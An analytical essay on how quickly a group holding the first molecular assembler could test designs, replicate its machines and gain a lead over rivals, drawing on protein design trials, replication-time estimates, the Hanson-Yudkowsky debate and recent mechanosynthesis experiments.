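Chips provide useful evidence about complexity but little about chemistry. Proteins are better evidence about chemistry because biologists can already make most of the proteins that a designer specifies. When a new protein fails, the cause is usually its design rather than its manufacture.

Much of the recent work concerns binders, small proteins designed to attach to a chosen target protein. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts the success rate of older methods generally below 1 per cent, or even 0.01 per cent, depending on the target, so designers had to make huge numbers of candidates and then improve the few that worked.

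The rate is now far higher. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a trial in which two Anthropic AI models designed binders for 16 targets. Two outside laboratories made the proteins exactly as designed and measured them without knowing the models' rankings. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. On the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound, as did 49 per cent of the designs that the models had ranked first. In *BoltzGen*, researchers chose nine targets unlike any protein with a known bound structure, tested no more than 15 designs against each, and got strong binders for two-thirds of them.

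The average success rate obscures large differences between targets. In Shanehsazzadeh's trial, 72 of 90 designs bound one target and none of 90 bound another. Successes were also concentrated among similar designs. Twelve designs bound TNF-alpha, a protein involved in inflammation for which several earlier efforts had found no binder. Those twelve came from only four of the 92 underlying shapes the laboratories tested, and eight were variants of a single shape. A stock of thousands of designs could likewise contain far fewer independent attempts than its size suggests.

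Binding is also a modest test. Shanehsazzadeh's trial did not check whether the proteins had the intended structure or did anything useful once attached. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports a competition with a harder test. Teams from 42 countries designed binders for CD20, a protein on the surface of certain blood cells, and the organisers built these into immune cells to see which made the cells multiply when they met the target. Of 12,000 designs, 707 did so, about 6 per cent, and the teams' rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent. The competition differed from Shanehsazzadeh's trial in too many ways for the gap between the trial's 27 per cent and the competition's 6 per cent to show how much requiring function lowers the success rate, but it would be surprising if it did not lower it at all.

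Designers do better when a protein only needs to take a certain shape. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* gathered results from 11 studies of single-chain proteins. Laboratories could produce 269 of the 614 designs as soluble proteins that did not clump and had the right local structure. The success rate was 88 per cent for one family of curved sheets and 21 per cent for a family of barrels. Most of the failures either did not dissolve or clumped together.

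That result should encourage Drexler's supporters, because insolubility and clumping affect floppy chains in water. A stiff block of diamond in a vacuum doesn't have to fold, and its shape is much easier to calculate. But protein designers have a well-understood set of 20 building blocks, a large archive of natural structures and decades of failures to learn from, all of which the leading force would lack. A designed protein of this kind is also a single part. A success rate of 27 or even 49 per cent is excellent for someone who can test thirty candidates and keep the best, but at that rate a machine with 100 different parts, all of which must work first time, would almost certainly fail.

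### Automated design

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler claimed that automated engineering would speed design-ahead. As computers took over more of the design work, the stock of designs could grow larger and more detailed before the first assembler ran.

The protein work supports him on speed. The AI models in Shanehsazzadeh's trial worked from a protocol of about 16,000 words that did not specify where on a target to aim or what shape to use. They read up on each target, chose a site, installed the design software, ran it and ranked the results. A campaign took 24 or 48 hours, and in the longer ones a model worked on 14 targets at once. People chose the targets, wrote the protocol and ordered the proteins but made no design decisions. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells to mark other proteins for disposal, 28 of the models' 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition.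 The models had an advantage over the human entrants because their reading list included the competition's results, but a leading force would also start from whatever others had published.

AI has made less progress in predicting which designs will fail. The models in the trial relied on scores from programs that predict how two proteins will fit together. These scores helped pick the better designs for a given target but hardly distinguished the hopeless targets from the easy ones. The typical design scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on the three worst targets and 0.72 on two of the successful ones. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that only laboratory tests can show which targets a campaign has succeeded on.

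*Beyond Structure and Affinity* also reports that most designed binders still fail in the laboratory and that the usual scores do not reliably predict which will succeed. The scores are improving, though. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* compared them on 3,766 binders that laboratories had already tested, and found that a newer score had 1.4 times the average precision of a common older one in identifying working designs.

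An assembler's products would be very different from the proteins on which these methods learned, and nobody has an archive of working diamond machinery from which a model could learn. The evidence is mixed on whether AI design gets worse away from natural examples. In Shanehsazzadeh's trial, only 3 of 90 designs bound one of the hard targets, BBF-14, a small barrel-shaped designed protein with no counterpart in nature. However, the target that nothing bound was an ordinary bacterial protein, and *BoltzGen* did well on unfamiliar targets.

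Chip companies have also taken up AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 per cent of participants said they had moved beyond trials and were using it to check designs, most often to find faults and write tests, though only 9.0 per cent had integrated it broadly. First-silicon success nevertheless fell between 2024 and 2026. AI may still have helped, because the chips became more complicated over the same period and the rate might have fallen further without it. But the fall does show that better design tools need not lead to more first-time successes, since engineers may use them to attempt harder designs. A leading force competing for military advantage would have the same temptation.

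### How much time testing would add

The evidence so far counts against untested designs working the first time, but an assembler would make each further attempt much quicker. A chip company typically waits months for a new version of a chip. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's proposed desktop system, with a mass of about a kilogram, could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components. At that speed, a corrected part might be ready the same morning.

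Engineers could also test many versions side by side. In *mBER*, researchers designed more than a million small antibodies and screened them against 145 targets, which gave over 100 million measurements. Some designs worked against 45 per cent of the targets. The experiment was large enough that the researchers didn't need to know in advance which designs would work. An assembler's owner could do the same with bearings or pumps. Wear tests would also be quick, because a part that moves a million times a second completes 86 billion cycles in a day.

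Testing subsystems separately avoids most of the problem that p^n, the chance that all n subsystems work, shrinks as n grows. If 100 subsystems each have a 99 per cent chance of working, on average one is faulty, and the engineers can replace it rather than start again. Separate tests can still miss faults that appear when the subsystems run together, which chip designers find hard to catch.

Suppose a product has 100 such faults when its owner first assembles it, and each round of building, testing and correction removes half of those that remain. After seven rounds, fewer than one is left on average. A chip maker, whose rounds last about three months, would need about 21 months. With an assembler, building might take an hour and an AI-assisted redesign a day or two, as in the protein campaigns. If testing and diagnosis took another day, the seven rounds would take about three weeks. If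 testing and diagnosis took two weeks per round because the faults were hidden in the way Yudkowsky described, the seven rounds would take nearly four months.

Faster manufacturing would hardly shorten some tests of new designs. An aircraft has to fly, a medical device has to stay in a body long enough to show its side effects, and a weapon has to work against defences that its designers may have misjudged. The assembler would also need debugging before anyone could tell whether a failed product was badly designed or badly made.

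Phoenix was more hopeful in 2003. He thought engineers could already design a nanofactory and many of its products in advance, and that a nanofactory might follow the first fabricator "quite soon". He may well be right about simple products. A leading force that wanted strong panels, or large numbers of identical solar cells, might need only a few days or weeks of testing. For its first complex machines, such as aircraft or weapons that steer themselves, a reasonable guess is three months to a year. That rules out a two-week revolution in military power, but a force two or three years ahead could still finish testing before its rivals caught up. The delay could also matter less in practice, because the force could keep multiplying its assemblers while its engineers tested the products.

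## How fast one assembler could become an industry

The leading force would be multiplying its assemblers during those months of testing. How much it had at the end of them would depend on its replication time, the time a manufacturing system needs to double its own capacity. If one assembler copies itself, and every copy starts copying as soon as it is finished, the number of assemblers after a time t is

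N = 2^(t/T),

where T is the replication time.

Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of his 1986 book, describes a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. He estimates that its arms, tape reader, chemical processors and computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumes a billion to leave a wide margin. Handling a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because each copy would also copy itself, there would be over 68 billion replicators after ten hours, whereas the original working alone would have made only 36 copies. The replicators would together weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days, although Drexler adds that the chemicals would run out long before then.

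A device weighing 10^-15 kg has to multiply its mass by 10^24 to become a million tonnes (10^9 kg) of machinery. That takes about 80 doublings, which is 22 hours at 1,000 seconds each, 80 days at one day each, and more than six and a half years at one month each. The starting number and the target size make little difference, since starting with a thousand assemblers instead of one would remove only ten doublings, and building ten million tonnes would add only three or four.

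If testing complex products takes three months to a year, a force whose assemblers double every day would have its million tonnes before its engineers finished testing. Cutting the doubling time from a day to 1,000 seconds would then help very little. If each doubling took a month, growth would take much longer than testing.

### How long one copy might take

Small machines can make their own weight in product much sooner than large ones. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, explains that a tool one-tenth as long has about a thousandth of the mass and works about ten times as fast, so it makes its own weight about 10,000 times sooner. A scanning probe microscope, which can move single atoms with a fine tip, weighs perhaps two kilograms. If it placed ten carbon atoms a second, it would need well over a hundred million billion years to make its own weight. Phoenix puts the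 time for a tool a million times smaller, 100 nanometres across, at about 100 seconds. He thinks even 10,000 seconds, about the time an inkjet printer takes to print its own weight in ink, would be good enough for a very worthwhile technology.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) looked for the fastest physically possible replication so that he could estimate how quickly runaway replicators could consume the biosphere. He estimated that a basic assembler with two arms and a simple computer would have at least 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might reduce this to one second, but he thought that was probably unachievable because faster arms produce more heat, which causes mistakes. A force sensor that is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time near room temperature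 would be wrong 3 per cent of the time at 500 kelvin (about 230°C) and 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvin.

All these figures are for mature machines with reliable chemistry, as is the estimate of perhaps fifteen minutes in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how molecular manufacturing might affect arms races. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower, use more energy, and need specialised feedstocks and facilities such as vats of fluid. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so molecular machinery can replicate this fast, but evolution has had billions of years to improve bacteria.

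Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, thought the first assembler would almost certainly be a large instrument, perhaps a modified scanning probe microscope that picked up ready-made parts and fitted them together one by one. Such an instrument would be useful for building the first small assembler rather than for copying itself. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle later proposed weighs about 4 × 10^-15 kg, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, roughly the weight of 200 billion carbon atoms. At ten atoms a second, building one would take more than 600 years. With ready-made parts of a thousand atoms each, at ten parts a second, it would take nearly eight months. Drexler's minimal assembler, with its 20 million atoms, would take about three weeks even at ten single atoms a second. If the large instrument counts as the first assembler, the time it takes to build the small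 one is part of exploitation time, and the 80 doublings begin only afterwards.

Growth would still be fast even if many copies were faulty. If half of all copies failed, each round would multiply the working population by 1.5 instead of two. Reaching a million tonnes would take about 136 rounds instead of 80, or 38 hours instead of 22 at Drexler's speed. The greater threat to growth is that machines break before they have replaced themselves. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a real replicator will probably wear out or suffer damage after some number of copies. If an early assembler lasted for only two copies, and 40 per cent of copies worked, each machine would leave 0.8 working successors on average and the population would die out.

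This problem is worse for larger replicators. At the early error rate of one in 100 million operations, a copy of Drexler's billion-atom replicator would contain about ten misplaced atoms, and only one copy in 22,000 would contain none. The design would have to work despite errors, or its owner would have to run it more slowly and carefully.

### From microscopic machines to large products

A vat of microscopic assemblers still has to make things that people can use. Phoenix calculated in his 2003 factory study that a single fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram.

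Drexler first considered a flat sheet covered with assembler arms, each adding about a hundred layers of atoms a second to a growing slab. The slab would be as thick as a sheet of paper after an hour and would take over a year to reach a metre. Faster arms could add a metre a day, but they might overheat. Freitas cites Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials typically gives off about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, unless the designer makes a special effort to save energy. At that rate, diamond growing a metre a day would release about four megawatts per square metre. Drexler's solution was to join small blocks in stages, as a nanofactory does, so that most of the heat comes off far from the final assembly.

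He also imagined growing a rocket engine in a vat. Assemblers would link up into a scaffold in the shape of the engine, build the structure from chemicals flowing through the scaffold, and then float away. The process would take less than a day. This too assumes a mature technology, since every assembler would have to determine its position in the plan and move inside the half-built engine.

Phoenix's factory is meant to be a much earlier and cruder machine than Drexler's mature desktop system, although its design assumes a working fabricator. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a tabletop version might weigh ten kilograms or less without coolant, make four kilograms of diamond-like product in three hours, and copy itself in as little as twelve hours. Drexler's system would need only about an hour to copy itself.

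Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Its executive director, Treder, concluded from Phoenix's study that each tabletop factory could make ten thousand more "pretty quickly" (*Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*). One factory working alone, at twelve hours a copy, would need almost 14 years. If the copies also made copies, it would take less than a week. At that rate, growing from ten kilograms to a million tonnes would take about two weeks, but some 53 of the 80 doublings from a microscopic device to a million tonnes come before the first tabletop factory is complete.

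A blogger writing as selenite0 reviewed the design and thought it could basically work, but would need a lot of support infrastructure and could not copy itself nearly that fast. This is a serious objection, because Phoenix's twelve hours is the time for the factory alone. The pumps, cooling plant, power supply and chemical works that purify the feedstock must also double, and the slowest of these to double limits how fast the whole system can grow.

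### Power, heat and feedstock

Half of the million tonnes would come from the last doubling. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, with at least a kilogram of feedstock for each kilogram of machinery, that final step would require the following:

| Replication time | Average power during the last doubling | Feedstock |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 50,000 gigawatts | 500 tonnes a second |
| One day | 580 gigawatts | 500,000 tonnes a day |
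| One month | 19 gigawatts | 17,000 tonnes a day |

Freitas estimates in *Nanomedicine* that humanity used about 12,000 gigawatts in 1998. Doubling a million-tonne industry in 1,000 seconds would take four times as much power. A large country could conceivably double it in a day, but would still need nearly two supertankers of purified chemicals delivered every day.

Early machines would probably need far more energy than the table assumes. Freitas and Merkle calculate that their first-generation assembler would use between 3,800 and 15,000 megajoules per kilogram to copy itself, 38 to 150 times as much. If the fabricators in a tabletop factory were equally wasteful, making four kilograms in three hours would give off at least 1.4 megawatts of heat, and the factory would have to run more slowly to avoid overheating. Drexler thinks that nearly reversible chemistry might need only 0.1 megajoules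 per kilogram, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

When power runs short, growth stops being exponential. A one-gigawatt power station can supply enough power to build ten kilograms a second, so assemblers that double every 1,000 seconds would be using all its output once they weighed ten tonnes. They would reach that point in less than 18 hours. After that they could add only about 860 tonnes a day, so the million tonnes would take more than three years.

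Freitas found the same slowdown on a planetary scale. In one of his cases, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds spread over the whole Earth, fuelled by plants and animals. When they together weigh about 5 × 10^10 kg, their waste heat has warmed the surface to 300 kelvin (27°C), the highest temperature the case allows. After that, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 take about seven months. An industrial programme would reach its limits much earlier, because its machines would be concentrated in a few places and limited to the power their owner could deliver there.

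The owner could use the assemblers to build more power stations, most obviously solar ones. Growth would then depend on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from a 2026 series on automated industry, describes a design for a plastic solar film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If molecular machines made this film at 100 megajoules per kilogram, it would pay back its energy in about three days. The power supply could then double every two days at best, however fast the assemblers were. Drexler's 2006 cost figures imply a film of ten grams per square metre. If that film worked as well and survived the weather, the power supply could double in about five hours.

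Storage and transmission lines also take energy to build. The same post concludes that nanotechnology could not avoid this energy use, and that an economy that needed storage and transmission lines would double in weeks. If all the work could be done next to the solar panels, the economy could still double in several days. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours on sunlight, but they do not have to generate electricity or hold up a large structure.

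Most of the raw material would be easy to find, since a million tonnes of carbon is tiny next to the world's coal reserves. Minor ingredients could cause more delay. Freitas calculates that a shortage of sulphur could make some existing replicator designs take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves if they have to forage for their own materials, though a government with a chemical industry could buy the sulphur.

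These limits make 1,000 seconds a believable replication time for mature assemblers up to a few tonnes, but not for a national industry. If mature machines doubled every 1,000 seconds up to ten tonnes, and every two days after that as their owner built more solar power, they would reach a million tonnes in about five weeks. If the later doublings took a week each, they would need about four months. The first generation of machines would replicate more slowly than mature ones, so several months to a year seems a better guess for a leading force that has only just built its first assembler.

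### How fast ordinary industry could double

The leading force's rivals would have factories too, and these might be growing quickly by then. In *The industrial explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that if AI did all cognitive work and robots did all manual work, factories and robots built with present technology could replicate themselves about once a year. They think tiny machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

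*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached a similar figure for present technology by a different method. It used the American government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots replaced its workers and it reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the system reinvested only half of what it made, output would double every 20 months.

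Nothing like this has happened yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* found that robot production has doubled about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025 but reached only about 16,000 a year, and a shortage of precision gears would currently cap it at roughly 500,000 a year. Binder's post *AI industrial takeoff part 1* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to economic growth.

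Slow assemblers might still fail to overtake an automated economy that doubled every year. An assembler that took a month to copy itself would need 80 months to grow into a million tonnes of machinery. In that time, an automated economy using conventional machinery could grow a hundredfold, and it would have started with billions of tonnes of factories, roads and power lines. Assemblers would have to double in days, or make much better products, to overtake it in time to matter.

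### What a lead is worth

If two groups have the same replication time and one starts earlier by a lead time L, then while both are growing the leader has

2^(L/T)

times as much capacity as the follower. With a replication time of one day, a lead of one week gives a ratio of 128 to 1. In Binder's automated economy, which doubles every year, a two-year lead gives only four to one. Gubrud made the same point about arms races, where each generation of replicators that a country loses roughly doubles its disadvantage.

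A leader can have many times more assemblers than a follower and still have too few to be useful. With a replication time of one month and a lead of one year, the leader has 4,096 assemblers when the follower gets its first, but together they weigh about four billionths of a gram. The leader reaches a million tonnes in month 80, when the follower has about 240 tonnes. The leader has enough machinery to do much with its advantage only in the last year or two before then.

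The ratio also stops growing when the leader reaches its limits of energy, heat or materials. The follower keeps doubling and, if it has equal resources, reaches the same limits a time L later, unless somebody stops it. With daily doubling, a one-week lead and a limit of a million tonnes, the leader is 128 times ahead on day 80 and 64 times ahead on day 81, and the follower catches up on day 87. If the lead is one year instead, the leader is at its limit for 285 days before the follower has one assembler, and for another 73 days the follower has less than one per cent of the leader's capacity.

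The follower may also have a better machine. Gubrud thought it unrealistic to expect the two sides' technologies to match exactly, since one side's replicators would reproduce faster than the other's. If the leader's assemblers double every two days and the follower's every day, a follower who starts 30 days late catches up on day 60, when each side has about a milligram of assemblers. A group that comes second with a good design could therefore overtake a group that rushed out a poor one, long before either had an industry.

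Finally, an assembler cannot copy itself while it is building an aircraft. Drexler estimated that a replicator could make something else of its own size as quickly as it could copy itself. With daily doubling, a leader that spent a week building aircraft would therefore produce seven times its machines' weight in them. A rival one week behind could spend that week copying assemblers and catch up in capacity, leaving the leader with only the aircraft as an advantage.

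## Whether the first assembler would arrive suddenly and stand alone

All these growth figures assume an assembler that can make every part of the next one. Drexler assumes that the leading force has such a machine from the first day, when its rivals have nothing like it, and that it needs nothing a rival could refuse to sell. An assembler could easily meet only one of these conditions. It might arrive without warning but depend on imported chips, or be self-sufficient but appear after decades of machines that were nearly as good.

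### Machines that make most of their own parts

Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a manufacturing system can make. A lathe that can cut half the parts of another lathe has a closure of 50 per cent by number of parts. The figure can be very different by weight or cost. A desktop factory might make 99 per cent of its own weight and still have to buy the computer chip that runs it, which could account for most of the cost.

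In "Total Nano Domination", a 2008 blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky used partial closure to argue that a sudden monopoly need not happen. A system can make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still be unable to make one last expensive chip. He imagined twenty-five countries racing, sharing some results and withholding others. By the time one of them has machines that copy themselves from purified feedstock, others have built similar machines on assembly lines. By the time one has machines that can live off raw materials in the environment, many others have reached the feedstock stage and still have their nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky offered this as a possibility, not a forecast, because any of the story's many details could be wrong.

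The intermediate stages matter because, as Hanson argued, the size of the leader's advantage depends on costs just before the breakthrough. For example, a factory might cost a million dollars if its owner has to buy every part, while the parts a factory makes for itself might cost almost nothing.

| Closure, by cost | Outside purchases per factory | Factories for 100 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
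| None | 1,000,000 dollars | 100 |
| 50 per cent | 500,000 dollars | 200 |
| 90 per cent | 100,000 dollars | 1,000 |
| 99 per cent | 10,000 dollars | 10,000 |
| 99.9 per cent (only raw materials and energy) | 1,000 dollars | 100,000 |

Gradual progress towards closure would remove the surprise and the most extreme cost advantages, but one group could still lead. A group that jumped from no closure to 99.9 per cent while its rivals stood still would have a thousandfold cost advantage. If its nearest rival had already reached 99 per cent, its advantage would be tenfold, which is still large. A leader who stayed one stage ahead would have an advantage of between two and ten times at every stage.

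The last step also changes how the number of factories grows. If each factory needs one chip from outside and the supplier can deliver 10,000 a month, the owner can add at most 10,000 factories a month, however fast they copy themselves. If factories made their own chips and doubled in number every day, a single factory would become more than 10,000 within two weeks and more than ten million about ten days later. This threshold is real, but a rival who saw it coming could stockpile chips, and a million would be enough for about twenty doublings. The threshold would matter most if the missing part was hard to stockpile, or if its few makers refused to sell.

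In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (2003) suggested that ordinary desktop factories might become common first if self-copying ones cost much more to design and build. Hanson also mentioned the simpler view that manufacturing will slowly become more precise and more automated, as it has for centuries. In a reply with the same title, Phoenix (2003) objected that some technologies improve much faster than others. Computers, for example, took off with the transistor and could not have done so with vacuum tubes.

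Phoenix is right that one new component can speed up a whole industry, but the transistor did not give its inventors control of computing. Yudkowsky similarly observes in his post that no group or country in the history of computers gained a lasting advantage and used it to take over the world.

### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

An assembler with complete closure might still be a poor way to make things. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), Hanson argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and he suspects that people picture the future in the same way. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. Most products are made far from where they are sold, with parts and materials from other distant places. Specialists who work near one another get so much better at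 their work that the gains easily exceed the cost of all this transport. Hanson notes that self-sufficient colonies would be easier to build in Antarctica or under the sea than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build them there.

Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP, and the physical capital used in it at about 5 per cent of GDP. The only direct benefit to expect from control over atoms is that this capital would become cheap. If it became free, the economy could produce roughly 5 per cent more with the same resources. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would require a factory that ran itself, with automatic quality control, waste management and error recovery. Hanson regarded this as a separate achievement that needed artificial intelligence far beyond what was available at the time.

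The 5 per cent figure probably understates what a leading force would gain. It measures the saving on goods people already buy, so it leaves out new products, and it averages over an economy made up mostly of services. A government that wanted ten thousand aircraft would care much more about the price of machinery than the average household does. But it would still need pilots, airfields and engineers, which an assembler would not make cheap.

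Hanson added to the argument in a 2008 post, "Whither Manufacturing?" In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on large machines. Personal computers won because sharing was a nuisance to administer. Hanson thinks people learned too much from this and now assume that everything must become small and local. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output therefore costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per tonne. The purified chemicals that feed a desktop factory might well still come from a few large plants, which a rival could own or bomb.

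Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that tried to do this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before anyone else had them. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Despite a long lead and a plan to build on it, the team had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubts that a look at a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's is only one case, and he was making software rather than factories.

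Hanson accepts that a high degree of autarky is physically possible, but asks whether people will choose it, given what it costs. His case is therefore strong for an ordinary market but weaker for an arms race. A government that feared an embargo might accept machines five times worse than the best specialised ones if they doubled every week and nobody could cut off their supplies. Hanson notes in "Whither Manufacturing?" that politics sometimes favours local production for this reason.

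A large country also doesn't need complete closure in a single device. Its first assembler could rely on the country's own mines, chemical works and power stations and still not depend on foreign suppliers. A company or a small country would need a far more self-sufficient machine. A large country has a similar advantage in research, since few governments could run an isolated project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In comments on Overcoming Bias, where the debate took place, Hanson wrote that the Manhattan Project was probably the largest isolated research project in history relative to the world economy, yet used only a small fraction of that economy. A reader replied that it used a large portion of the best scientists in the relevant fields.

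### Yudkowsky on absorbing the supply chain

Yudkowsky thought a self-sufficient factory would be dangerous because it could improve without outside help. Engelbart's team had to get its chips from chip makers and its power from an electric company. It could not improve the chips or cut the price of the power, so its progress could compound only through its own work. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart would have taken over the world even with his own chip factory. A molecular factory that made its own machinery and solar cells would put its owner in a much stronger position, because the owner could use each improvement to make the next.

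Yudkowsky compared sending two machines back in time. He guessed that if a modern computer were sent to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because the computing industry depends on a supply chain of chip factories. He thought someone who received a future nanofactory, with a library of designs that included fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, might be able to do it. If they failed, it would be because they lacked new designs or were slow to use the old ones, not because they lacked factories.

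The example depends heavily on the library of designs. Yudkowsky says that he does not expect nanotechnology to appear from nowhere with such a library, and a leading force that had to debug its own designs would be much less formidable than the lucky recipient in 1950. The comparison is best read as a claim about closure alone, that a machine that depends on an industry is of limited use without it unless the machine can build that industry itself.

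He also argued that closure makes races less stable. Today, a laboratory that announces a battery 50 per cent better than existing ones changes little, because someone still has to build a plant to make it. If every country had self-sufficient factories, a defence ministry might have five minutes before its rival's weapons all contained the new battery. His most extreme example is emulated human researchers who think ten thousand times faster than people, so a fifty-minute lead would equal almost a year of human work.

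In these examples, both sides already have advanced factories. The examples are evidence that a world full of assemblers would be dangerous and that small leads would matter more in it. They provide much less evidence about whether the first assembler would put its owner far ahead on the day it started working.

Hanson replied that automated production need not be local, since several groups might each automate one stage of manufacturing and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy from computing. The typical computer did its hard calculations itself instead of sending them elsewhere, even though sending information cost almost nothing and specialised hardware was faster for many tasks. He admitted that this proved nothing. Much of the heaviest computing has since moved to distant data centres with specialised chips, which fits Hanson's view better.

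The two men agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggests, and both expected automation to increase gradually. Yudkowsky compared it with DNA sequencing, where he expected human operators to look after larger and larger systems until, in some cases, they were no longer needed. He found a smooth path to nanotechnology believable, mainly because design and debugging would remain difficult even after manufacturing became easy.

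Yudkowsky also thought the outcome would probably depend on whether the competitors shared their technology. If they did, even the leading one would control only a small part of the progress and could not dominate the others, but without sharing, one could pull ahead through compound growth. For artificial intelligence, by contrast, he expected a single discovery to be enough whether or not people shared.

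Hanson warned in the same exchange that a group that expects a fight to the finish will refuse to share or trade, and that this refusal may start the fight. A country that cannot buy parts abroad has a strong reason to make more of them itself. The race could therefore lead to self-sufficiency as well as result from it.

### What laboratories can build now

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academic researchers paid little explicit attention to molecular manufacturing, though a few small non-profit organisations did. Related fields such as DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active. The closest thing to Drexler's mechanosynthesis has since come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, it was formerly Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company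 bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle helped develop the ideas behind the experiments and co-wrote the main papers, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

The company uses an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. A normal one moves a very sharp tip over a surface and forms an image from the tiny current between them. In the company's version, tall molecules standing on one silicon surface act as the tips, and a flat silicon chip above them is the building site. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) shows an early use of the method, in which a molecule bonds to a chosen hydrogen atom on the chip and pulls it off.

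In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to build with carbon. Each of their molecular tools carries a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom, capped with an iodine atom. The operators use voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms. They remove the iodine cap, line up the tool with this spot and turn off the voltage. Then they repeatedly bring the surfaces together and pull them apart, each time going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper and then taking an image, until the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As the surfaces separate, the pair's bond to the germanium breaks, and the pair settles across the gap between the two silicon atoms. The operators then move to a fresh molecule for the next pair.

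This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team also added a second carbon pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, and the success rate for each step ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. Multiplied together, these rates give about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

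These results count against the strongest form of Smalley's objection. He expected the atom being moved to often stick to the tool, but here the carbon usually came off. A simplified calculation had put the two competing bonds at almost equal strength, with the germanium bond very slightly stronger, so it would not have reliably predicted which one broke. But the experiments add only a few reactions to Smalley's short list, and they took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Their error rates are also millions of times higher than the one in 100 million that Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate.

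The range of operations is growing. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes tools that carry a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. In *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, Blue, Ahmed and colleagues report adding and removing individual silicon atoms as well as carbon pairs. Removal could become useful for correcting mistakes.

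Cowie and colleagues give no building rate, but taking an image after every approach must make the work slow. An experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States gives a better idea of speed. Researchers there built an AI system that runs a scanning tunnelling microscope, as AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported in September 2026. The software finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface, assigns each one a position and learns from its successes how hard and how fast to push. Techno-Science's *This AI builds a material, molecule by molecule* reports that the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern in about 900 operations, over more than 25 hours. The pattern had the electronic behaviour the researchers wanted. An operator still had to repair the microscope's tip from time to time.

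At that pace, making 20 million placements, one for each atom in Drexler's minimal assembler, would take about 1,500 years. Oak Ridge's system also pushes molecules across a surface rather than bonding them into a solid. It has advanced the automation, which Hanson considered a separate problem, and CBN's experiments have advanced the chemistry.

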